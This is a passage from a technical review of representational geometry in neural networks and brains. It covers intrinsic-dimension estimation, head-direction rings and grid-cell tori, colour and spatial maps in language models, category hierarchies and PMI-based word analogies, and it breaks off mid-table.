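Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch to test whether networks need massive activations. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation step at the output of each block reduced this to 520, while attention sinks remained about as common and the model predicted text slightly better. When they instead trained only on positions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the largest value rose to 38,470 and sinks became much rarer. Zeroing these values severely damages a trained model because its later layers depend on them, but a network trained differently can work without them. The largest values in the cloud are thus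 by-products of a common design and do not represent a concept.

### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

PCA counts flat directions, so a thin sheet that curves through space can seem to have many dimensions, although its intrinsic dimension is two. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used estimator that needs only the distances from each point to its nearest (r₁) and second-nearest (r₂) neighbours.

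Suppose the points lie on a d-dimensional manifold and have constant density near the chosen point. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. Let V₁ be the volume of the ball that reaches the nearest neighbour, and V₂ the volume of the shell between the two neighbours. These volumes are independent and have the same exponential distribution, so the probability that V₂/V₁ is at most t is t/(1 + t). Since V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)^d − 1, setting t = r^d − 1 gives

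P(r₂/r₁ ≤ r) = 1 − r^(−d)

The density has cancelled out. The logarithm of the ratio therefore exceeds s with probability e^(−ds), and its mean is 1/d. Averaging over N points and inverting gives the estimate

d ≈ N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, leaving out the largest 10% because a few extreme ratios can ruin the fit. On 2,500 points from a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated the dimension as 2.01.

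When d is large, different values of d give similar ratios. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, but only about 3.5% further in 20 dimensions. The estimate also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. With samples of about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose with larger samples because the nearest neighbours were so close that noise determined their distances. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) develops a version that uses more distant neighbours, which is less sensitive to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale.

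Scale also affects whether an estimate of intrinsic dimension reflects the geometry of a feature. In a large sample of sentences about weekdays, the nearest neighbours of a sentence about Thursday will mostly be other sentences about Thursday. The estimate then describes how those sentences differ from one another, and the circle formed by the weekdays hardly affects it.

### How the estimate changes across layers

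In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension in image networks rises towards the middle layers and falls towards the output. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in language models. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) also reports a peak, and cites Valeriani and colleagues (2023) among earlier evidence that activations are low-dimensional. Untrained models have no peak, and random text gives a much lower one, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Probes for syntax and meaning also begin to work fairly well on activations from around the peak.

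The intrinsic dimension of activations is small compared with their number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 for six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 across models with up to 4,096 coordinates.

Different choices of points can lead to opposite results. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the cloud formed by the tokens of a single prompt and found that shuffling the tokens raised the cloud's dimension. The 2024 work instead compared representations of many inputs, and found that random text lowered the peak in dimension.

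*The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) considers only the last token of multiple-choice questions. In the late layers, the intrinsic dimension was lower in the set-ups where activations clustered more clearly by answer letter. This fits the idea that fewer coordinates are needed once a model has selected an answer. But the link to answer letters came from examining the clusters, because the dimension alone does not identify the concept that the activations encode. It also does not show whether later layers use that concept.

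A low intrinsic dimension is also compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. If 20 one-dimensional features are active in a text and their strengths vary freely, nearby activations fill a 20-dimensional region, even if the model can store thousands of other features. Ten features with two free coordinates each would also give an estimate of 20, so the estimate does not determine whether the features are directions or curved surfaces.

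### Testing whether there is a manifold

These estimates assume that the points lie on a manifold, which looks like flat space of a fixed dimension around every point. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests this assumption on token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The test gives a separate p-value for each token and rejects the assumption for some tokens in Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, including ordinary words such as "Georgia" and "Environmental".

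If the hypothesis fails, a single dimension estimated for the whole vocabulary averages over regions with different structure. The result is not evidence against the weekday circles, which researchers found in later layers, where context has changed the activations. A set can also contain smooth curves without being a manifold. For example, the union of a sheet and a line that pierces it has no single dimension at the point where they meet. Sparse sums of features would produce many such junctions, because texts with different numbers of active features lie on pieces of different dimension. Some newer methods therefore model the activations in pieces. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) gives each region its own low-dimensional subspace.

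## Maps of space and colour in brains and in language models

An estimate of intrinsic dimension can distinguish a curve from a sheet, but not a closed loop from an open arc. Neuroscientists faced this problem when recording from cells that track where an animal is and which way it faces. Their results are among the clearest examples of curved representations and provide a standard for judging similar claims about language models.

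### Tuning curves and population codes

A neuron's tuning curve gives its firing rate for each value of some variable. In *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, Wang and Zhang (2020) describe an ideal head-direction cell, which fires fastest when the animal's head points in one direction, wherever the animal stands. A single cell's firing rate leaves the direction ambiguous, because a rate halfway up the curve fits one direction on each side of the peak. The combined rates of several cells with different preferred directions remove the ambiguity, and neuroscientists call this combined representation a population code. The rates form a vector, much like an artificial neural network's activation.

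Suppose cell i prefers the direction θᵢ and has the tuning curve

rᵢ(θ) = 1 + cos(θ − θᵢ) = 1 + cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ

The vector of all rates is then a constant vector, plus cos θ times one fixed vector, plus sin θ times another. It stays in a plane as the head turns, and it traces a circle if the preferred directions are evenly spaced. Narrower tuning curves add terms in 2θ, 3θ and so on, each of which adds another plane. For bell-shaped curves with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the first plane accounts for 64% of the variance and the second for 28%. The ring's intrinsic dimension is still one, but the ring extends across several planes, so a plot of two principal components shows only part of it.

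### The ring for head direction

Persistent homology can detect a ring in data without plotting it. It places a ball around every point and enlarges them all at the same rate. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch when their radius reaches 0.43, enclosing a hole that closes when their radius reaches 1. Noise also produces holes, but they usually close soon after they appear. A cloud of points with one connected piece and one long-lasting hole has the topology of a ring.

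In 2019 neuroscientists applied this method to the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain, in seven mice foraging in an open space. They used every cell recorded there (37, 10 and 22 cells in three of the mice), whether or not it responded to direction. The firing rates formed a ring, though PCA often failed to show it. The researchers fitted a closed curve to the points and treated the position along it as an angle. This angle, computed without using the animal's behaviour, closely matched the measured head direction, apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction of rotation. In one session it accounted for about 94% of the covariance between cells, compared with 75% for the measured direction. The ring therefore seems to follow the brain's estimate of direction, which can differ slightly from the true one.

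During REM sleep, when the animal's movements no longer drove the cells, their activity stayed on almost the same ring. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports the same result from published mouse recordings, where the activity formed one component with one hole in both waking and REM sleep. In non-REM sleep, the 2019 analysis found a cone. The angle around the cone still corresponded to the direction, and the distance from the tip corresponded to the overall firing rate, much as distance from the tip of GPT-2's weekday cone tracks intensity.

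Activity that left the ring tended to return to it. This is characteristic of a continuous attractor, a continuous set of states that a circuit can maintain without input and returns to after a disturbance. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) argue that researchers can now rigorously claim that brains build such attractors and compute with them.

In fruit flies, the ring is visible in the anatomy. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes compass neurons whose activity forms a single bump in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain. The bump moves around the doughnut as the fly turns, even in darkness. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, experimenters briefly stimulated neurons that send input to the compass neurons, and the bump jumped to a new position. If the fly steers by the bump, it should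 then turn to compensate. It typically did, and the turn brought the bump back to its original position in 40% of trials.

### Place cells and the grid-cell torus

A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. The regions of different cells overlap and together cover a room, so the cells have a different pattern of activity for each location, and these patterns form a curved sheet. Researchers have compared place cells with the features that a language model uses to count characters in a line.

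Grid cells, in a neighbouring part of the brain, fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern, and are grouped into modules. According to *Hexagons all the way down*, the cells of one module share the spacing and orientation of their pattern and differ only in how far it is shifted. When an animal walks one period along the pattern, the whole module therefore returns to its earlier state. The same happens along a second direction, so the module's states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

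Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, needed to record many cells at once to test this, because a torus has far more states to cover than a ring. They recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules, each with 65 to 149 purely spatial grid cells during foraging. They reduced each module's firing rates to six principal components and applied the homology method. A torus should give one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed these features, which lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

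These counts alone do not prove that the surface is a torus, because a sphere with two separate loops attached has the same counts. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, the surface must also be two-dimensional around every point, have no edges or singular points, and be orientable, meaning that it has two distinct sides. Gardner and colleagues also found that the vast majority of cells each fire in a single patch on the torus, which is further evidence for that shape.

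The rats also ran on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the hexagonal patterns. The torus remained, and each cell's patch on it moved by an average of 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees in shuffled data. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's location did. The torus also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module that lacked it in both had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to reveal it.

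The torus follows from a periodic code, in which one module gives the animal's location only up to a whole number of periods. It cannot simply be a copy of the space in which the animal moves, because a room is not a torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* supports this with head-fixed mice that could only run forwards or backwards on a wheel, and whose grid cells still formed a torus.

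Gardner and colleagues attribute the torus to connections among the cells, since only attractor models predict that it persists unchanged across environments and sleep. However, in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) used real data and a simple model and found that rhythmic firing plays a key part in whether the torus appears. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds made little difference to the torus or to the hexagonal patterns. Homology alone therefore seems to be weak evidence for any particular wiring, although the result does not make the torus an artefact.

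### How the evidence from brains differs

A moving animal passes through every direction or location, so its recordings have few gaps. Many experiments on language models instead use a short list of words. Seven weekdays, for example, give seven clusters, and a closed curve through them is partly an interpretation. In the brain, the ring and the torus persist during sleep, which shows that they do not depend on current input. Language models have no equivalent test, because a transformer computes only in response to tokens. Neuroscientists also make a stronger claim when they call an attractor a "manifold", because they are describing how activity changes after a disturbance as well as where the points lie.

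Researchers can intervene better in language models than in brains because they can read and set every coordinate of a model's activation. The fly experimenters could make the bump of activity jump, but they could not set every compass neuron to encode a chosen heading. The mouse recordings sampled a few dozen cells from a region with several thousand.

### Colour similarity learned from text

Colour is a good test for language models because psychologists have measured how people perceive it. The CIELAB space gives every colour three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look to people. Hue is the angle in the plane of a and b, so colours of equal lightness and strength form a ring.

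Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two spaces without matching their axes. For N items, it computes the similarity of every pair in each space, giving two N × N tables, and then correlates the tables. Rotating either space does not change the result. The score depends on all the distances, so two spaces can share a topology, such as a ring, and still have a low score.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used RSA to compare CIELAB with three text-only transformers: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took the 18 commonest colour terms from a study in which 51 Americans named 330 colour chips. Each term's position in CIELAB was the average of the chips that people gave that name. For the models, they put each term into 366 sentences such as "the red skirt is there" and averaged the activations. They converted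 a CIELAB distance d into a similarity with

similarity = exp(−0.001 d²)

Two colours at a distance of 10 have a similarity of 0.90. Similarity falls to 0.08 at a distance of 50 and to almost zero at 100, so beyond a certain distance all pairs of colours count as about equally different.

They compared the tables using Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer reached 0.24, so the model and CIELAB agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was significant, but BERT's representation was far from a copy of colour space.

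Much of this colour structure could come from simple text statistics. Vectors from fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. A table of which words occur within three words of a colour term scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models capture colour space markedly better than simple co-occurrence statistics. However, 0.24 is the best result from many layers, and BERT's average over layers was 0.19, below fastText.

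Their second test favours the models slightly more. They trained a linear map from term vectors to the CIELAB coordinates of the chips and measured how much more variance it explained than a map trained on shuffled coordinates. BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods. These high scores are weak evidence about the models, though, because each chip's input was an average of term vectors weighted by how often people had chosen each term, so the input already contained the human naming data. Without the penalty on large weights, any 18 linearly independent vectors, even random ones, would give exactly the same fit.

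Later experiments tested models' answers rather than their activations. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave text-only models a few examples that tied words to a simple world, such as "left" in a grid drawn with text characters. The largest model also handled several concepts missing from the examples, such as "right". They suggest that text alone may teach models a structure rich enough to connect to the world with little further data.

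In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of 14 colours, two at a time. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89, and the correlation exceeded 0.6 for all three models. When the researchers used GPT-4's ratings to place similar colours close together, the colours formed a colour wheel. The same method applied to GPT-3's ratings of musical notes gave a helix with one turn per octave.

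GPT-4 was also trained on images, but this does not seem to explain its score, because its advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch. A more serious problem is that Marjieh and colleagues wrote the colours as hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could compare numbers without any map of colour. Their other experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation, because GPT-4, when asked to name 330 colours, used different categories in Russian and in English for the same codes. In Russian it used separate words for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do. Still, the model's answers cannot show whether it stores a colour wheel or works out each comparison when asked.

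### Hue and lightness in activations

Bhalla and colleagues found that colours form a paraboloid in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. In a PCA projection of layer 19, it looks like a bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as the other coordinate. Goodfire describes the model's colour geometry as an HSL manifold, after hue, saturation and lightness. A surface has only two coordinates, so saturation must either depend on hue and lightness in the chosen colours or place points off the bowl. The projection shows a resemblance to human colour space, but it does not show that distances along the surface match perceived differences.

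Other evidence suggests that colour representations in language models match human perception poorly. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares activations with CIELAB layer by layer and finds only weak alignment in text-only models. The alignment peaks in the middle layers and collapses at the output. Yet the models arrange colour words compactly and in a way that is partly shared across languages, and at the best-aligned layers they reach 96.7% accuracy on colour classification. A model can thus classify colours well without reproducing the distances that people perceive. This is also compatible with the bowl, because stretching parts of a ring changes the distances between hues but not their order.

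*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) shows such stretching in models that also process images. One hundred hues spaced evenly on the HSV colour wheel used in computer graphics formed a closed loop in the activations, but the greens were bunched together. The paper attributes this to the categories of natural language. Perception may also explain some of it, because equal steps on the HSV wheel do not look equal. The 30 degrees from green to yellow-green span a CIELAB distance of about 19, while the 30 from red to orange span about 40. Comparing the loop with CIELAB as well as HSV would help separate the two explanations.

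### Latitude, longitude and year

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of things such as places, songs, films and books, and reported that linear probes could recover latitude, longitude and dates from the models' activations. They concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. Part of such a map may come from word co-occurrence. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that co-occurrence recovers some properties of geographical maps.

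A successful linear probe does not show that the points lie on a straight line. Suppose a model places the years 1950 to 2020 evenly along a semicircle:

θ = 180° × (year − 1950) / 70,  activation = (cos θ, sin θ)

The best linear probe for the year uses only the first coordinate and explains 98.6% of the variance in the year. It predicts about 1957 for 1950 and 2013 for 2020, errors that would be easy to mistake for noise. It ignores the second coordinate, which accounts for 16% of the variance in the activations and measures how close a year is to the middle of the range. That coordinate exceeds 0.975 only in the 1980s, so a weighted sum and a threshold can pick out that decade. This would be impossible if the years lay on a straight line, because any threshold that included the 1980s would also include all earlier or all later years.

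Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for this missing information in Llama 2-7b, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 works released since 1950 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The method searches for any smooth function of the year, not just the year itself, that a weighted sum of the activation can predict. At layer 16, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, which is consistent with the earlier probes. Several other functions were also predictable, and together they approximately separated the seven decades. The activations therefore follow a curve that bends through several dimensions. The separation is far from clean, because the five functions that distinguish the decades had test R² values of only 0.34 to 0.44.

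For places, Modell found functions that were easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, so those coordinates are not the model's best-represented spatial features. After a rotation, many of the leading 32 functions were large in a single US state and small elsewhere, much like place cells. Modell chose the rotation to make each function large in as few places as possible, and any other rotation would describe the same surface, so the resemblance is weak evidence that brains and the model share a code.

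Modell also tested whether the model uses the time curve. Adding vectors from the curve to the activation of a work's title moved the predicted release year towards the chosen year. The effects were largest at layers 8 and 14 and almost absent from layer 20 onwards. The experiment covered only release years, so the evidence for the map of places comes only from probes.

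## How categories and hierarchies are laid out

Years and latitudes lie on a scale, but most nouns name categories, and categories nest. For example, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. If a model has one direction for each of these categories, the directions may be systematically related. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived such a relation for a model's last layer and tested it on more than 900 categories.

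### An inner product for concepts

A language model gives every token y a score h · u_y, where h is the last activation and u_y is a learned vector called the token's unembedding vector. These scores determine the probability of each possible next token. Angles between unembedding vectors mean little by themselves, because multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A can change the angles without changing the scores.

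Park and colleagues use this freedom to choose what they call a causal inner product, which puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. For example, "king" can change to "queen" (sex) or to "roi" (language), and either change is possible without the other. Under this inner product, a concept also has the same direction among the unembedding vectors as among the activations. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

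g(y) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u_y − mean of u)

After whitening, the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in all directions.

### Animal, mammal and dog

Adding a vector v to the transformed activation changes the log-odds between two words by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)). A vector a for "animal" should make animal words likelier without favouring dogs over eagles, so it needs the same dot product with every animal word. It also needs a single dot product with all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes that 0. One can then scale a so that

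a · g(y) = |a|² for animal words, and 0 for all other words

The concept now has a length as well as a direction, so its vector can be added to and subtracted from others. Let m be the vector for "mammal", defined in the same way. The argument for orthogonality has three steps:

1. Dogs and eagles are both animals, so a · (g(dog) − g(eagle)) = |a|² − |a|² = 0. Adding a does not change the odds of mammals against other animals.
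2. The offset m − a has the dot product |m|² − |a|² with mammal words and −|a|² with other animals. Adding it favours mammals over other animals but no mammal over another, so it represents the contrast between mammals and other animals.
3. Under the causal inner product, this contrast has the same direction whether one adds it to activations or reads it off the unembedding vectors. Since adding a does not affect the contrast, a · (m − a) = 0.

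Applying the same argument to the vector d for "dog" gives a · d = |a|² and m · d = |m|², so (m − a) · (d − m) = 0. The dog vector is therefore the sum of three vectors at right angles to each other, a for being an animal, m − a for being a mammal and d − m for being a dog.

The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" share an "animal" component. If this component has length 2, and each category adds a component of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 4/5. Park and colleagues point out that an SAE may therefore have trouble separating the "mammal" and "bird" directions, which is one reason some dictionary designs build in a hierarchy.

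### Categories as simplices

Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, by the shape whose corners are the alternatives' vectors. They prove that this shape is a simplex (a triangle for three corners, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can give the alternatives any probabilities. If three category vectors lay on one line, no movement along it could make the third category more likely without also changing the odds between the first two. When the vectors form a triangle, moving towards the third corner at right angles to the opposite side makes the third category more likely and leaves those odds unchanged.

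A circle restricts a model's answers in a similar way. If the unembedding vectors of the seven weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle in a plane, their scores would rise to a single peak and fall away on both sides. The two most likely days would therefore always be neighbours, and could never be Monday and Thursday. A model can still use a circle in earlier layers, where Engels and colleagues found theirs, and then spread the days into more dimensions before it answers.

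### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 2,048 coordinates per activation. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have nearly equal values.

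The held-out 30% of the words had projections near 1 on average (in units of the vector's length), while random words had projections near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and its child's offset was close to 0, as predicted, but not without whitening. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

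They also tested the vectors by adding them to activations. Adding the contrast from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair of words still changed by a factor of about three. The experiment adds little to the earlier measurements, because the change in log-odds at the last layer is just a dot product that doesn't depend on the text, and the vectors came from the same words.

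### Would made-up categories pass?

Critics replied that most of this would happen with any categories. In 2024 *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reported similar plots after running Park and colleagues' code on emotions and on five nonsense categories of unrelated words. Random, untrained unembedding vectors also produced similar plots. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, and whitening pushes a vocabulary's vectors towards the same arrangement. Lee and colleagues also note that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal when the concepts are not causally separable.

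An example in the critique has a vocabulary of six letters and a six-dimensional activation space, where whitening can make the letters' vectors exactly orthogonal. In the example, a, b and c form a category, and a alone forms a subcategory. If each category's vector is the average of its letters' vectors, the parent category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the subcategory's vector and its own, even though the categories are meaningless.

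In a comment on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Park replied that the plot that seemed to show joy and sadness at right angles had not used a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and its difference from joy was 0.68. Park also described new controls, including one in which a random category replaced the parent and the cosine with the child's offset was far from 0.

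High dimensionality alone would give a cosine far from 0. If m and a are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between m − a and a is −0.71. For the offset to be at right angles to the parent a, the two vectors must overlap enough that m · a = |a|². Made-up categories meet this condition because the child's words are also in the parent's list. Park and colleagues confirmed this with shuffled vectors, then weakened the effect by drawing 70% of the words separately for each category. The cosine moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones. This control is the best answer to *Intricacies*, which discusses the earlier plots but not the control.

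The control shows that words in a real category share something that appears in any large sample of them, but not that the model represents the hierarchy. For example, the made-up parent "bird or metal" would pass the test even with separate samples if the average vectors b and c for birds and metals were at right angles and had equal length. The parent's average would be p = (b + c)/2, so p · b = |b|²/2 = |p|², and p · (b − p) = 0.

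A better control would exclude the child's words when estimating the parent vector. For example, one could estimate the animal vector from birds, fish and reptiles, then check whether mammal words have the same dot product with it as held-out birds do. "Bird or metal" would fail this test, because a vector estimated from metals alone has a dot product of about 0 with birds. Running the same test on untrained vectors would show how much whitening contributes. The similarity between siblings such as mammal and bird is better evidence than orthogonality, because it disappeared after shuffling in Park and colleagues' data.

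The simplices are even weaker evidence, because any four vectors chosen at random in 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron. One reader of the earlier critique drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but with corners closer to the centre. The size of a simplex and how tightly the words cluster at its corners are therefore better evidence than its existence. Park acknowledged that the words are somewhat dispersed in practice.

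### Trees and squared distance

Suppose every edge of a tree has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and each node's vector is the sum of the edges from the root down to it. With "animal" as the root, let e₁ lead from animal to mammal, e₂ from mammal to dog, and e₃ from animal to bird. Then

dog − bird = e₁ + e₂ − e₃, and |dog − bird|² = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

The path from dog to bird also has three edges. The squared distance between any two nodes equals the length of the path between them, because the edges above their closest common ancestor cancel and each remaining edge adds 1.

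Straight-line distance cannot match path length in most trees. If a node has three neighbours, each is one step from the node and two steps from the other neighbours. To match these distances, the node would have to be the midpoint of every pair of neighbours, which is impossible for three different points.

Hewitt and Manning applied this rule to syntax in 2019. A dependency parse is a tree that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, as a subject is linked to its verb. Their structural probe learns a matrix B for which

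|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of edges between words i and j

After training on parsed sentences, the probe recovered much of the parse trees from the activations of ELMo and BERT, though this alone does not show that the models use those trees.

The squared distance ignores the direction of each step, so it shows that two words are linked but not whether one is the other's subject or object. Bhalla and colleagues cite 2024 work by Diego-Simón and colleagues, who found a polar code in which the distance between two words indicates whether they are linked and the direction indicates the type of link. But if all links of one type share a direction, two of them in a row give a squared distance of 4 instead of 2, so such a code cannot match path length exactly in every sentence.

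### Hierarchies from word statistics

Word co-occurrence may be enough to produce a hierarchical layout of meanings, without any special mechanism. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. They prove that, for vectors that reflect these frequencies, the leading principal components separate the broad branches of a regular tree first and finer branches later. In a small tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They report the same order in the fixed word vectors of word2vec, a method similar to fastText, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

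In this account, as in Park and colleagues', the offsets are roughly orthogonal, but squared distance does not equal path length. For the organism tree, the fitted dot product between words k steps apart is 1.967 e^(−1.235k). The squared distance is then 2.8 for one step, 3.6 for two and 3.9 for four, whereas orthogonal unit steps would give 1, 2 and 4. The fitted distance therefore hardly distinguishes distant relatives from close ones. Measuring this curve in a language model would show which description fits better.

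All these results on word hierarchies concern the last layer, because Park and colleagues' inner product is defined only there. Their method also requires concepts that can be named with a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to intermediate layers and to names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" for a baseball player. Nava and Wyart also cite evidence that linear maps of activations can recover distances in WordNet.

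### The tree of life in a genomic model

The evolutionary tree has measured branch lengths. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) looked for this tree in Evo 2, a model the Arc Institute trained to predict DNA sequences. The researchers measured the distances among more than 2,400 species of bacteria by the mutations separating them in 120 marker genes. Similar DNA would produce similar activations even if the model had not learned the tree, so they sampled regions at random from each genome and averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32.

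One study linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between species along these links. The route's length rose roughly linearly with evolutionary distance for all but the most distant pairs. The study then trained a linear map to a few dimensions so that cosine similarity in them would match evolutionary distance. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.98, and these dimensions held about 70% of the variance. For branches of the tree left out of training, the correlation was about 0.9.

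The fit is consistent with the squared-distance rule, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × their cosine. But this tree has thousands of edges, so they cannot each have a separate direction in ten dimensions. The high correlation probably reflects the oldest splits, since most pairs of species are only distantly related.

It is less clear that the model represents ancestry itself. Goodfire could predict positions in the ten dimensions, with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often combinations of up to four nucleotides occur in each genome. Related species tend to have similar frequencies, so a model that tracked only these frequencies would also produce much of the tree. Testing species with similar frequencies but distant ancestry would help distinguish the two explanations. Caution is also warranted because *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*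 reports that protein models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, even when they predict masked parts of a sequence well.

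## How co-occurrence statistics produce parallelograms and circles

Nava and Wyart derived their word hierarchies from counts of how often two words appear near each other in text. Researchers had already used such counts to explain the parallelogram, the best-known pattern in word vectors. In 2026 they extended the explanation to circles, curves and spheres.

### Parallelograms from mutual information

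In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, which trains each word's vector to predict nearby words. Simple arithmetic on these vectors could complete analogies:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

The vector from "man" to "king" is nearly the same as the vector from "woman" to "queen", so the four word embeddings form an approximate parallelogram, even though they are not explicitly trained to do so.

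The usual explanation starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

The pointwise mutual information of words i and j is PMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))], where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words appear within a short window of each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that a common version of word2vec implicitly factorises the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. It learns a vector wᵢ for each word and a vector cⱼ for each neighbouring word, so that wᵢ · cⱼ is close to PMI(i, j) minus that constant.

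Now suppose that, for every word x in the vocabulary,

P(x | king) / P(x | queen) = P(x | man) / P(x | woman)

If "beard" is five times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it must also be five times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Taking logarithms gives

PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = PMI(man, x) − PMI(woman, x)

One can replace each PMI value with its dot product, and the constants cancel:

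(w_king − w_queen − w_man + w_woman) · c_x = 0 for every x

If the vectors c_x span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them. The bracketed vector is then zero, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

In real text the ratios are never exactly equal. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, trace the parallelogram to words that paraphrase one another, and they give explicit error terms. A revised version of *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) states assumptions that its proofs need. These derivations leave open why the ratios should match and how many dimensions the vectors need.

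### A worked case with two attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each word has yes-or-no attributes, each of which affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The ratios then match as a result.

Take two attributes, royalty and sex. Suppose that two words that agree on royalty occur together 1.6 times as often as chance predicts, and two that disagree 0.4 times as often. For sex, let the factors be 4/3 and 2/3. Independence means that one multiplies the factors, so king and queen occur together 1.6 × 2/3 ≈ 1.07 times as often as chance, and king and woman 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27 times. Write r = 1 for royal words and −1 for others, and g = 1 for male words and −1 for female ones. With logarithms to base 2,

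PMI(i, j) = rᵢrⱼ + 0.5 gᵢgⱼ − 0.41

The constant does not affect the analogy. The other two terms are the dot product of vectors of the form (r, 0.71g):

| Word | Royalty | Sex |
|---|---|---|
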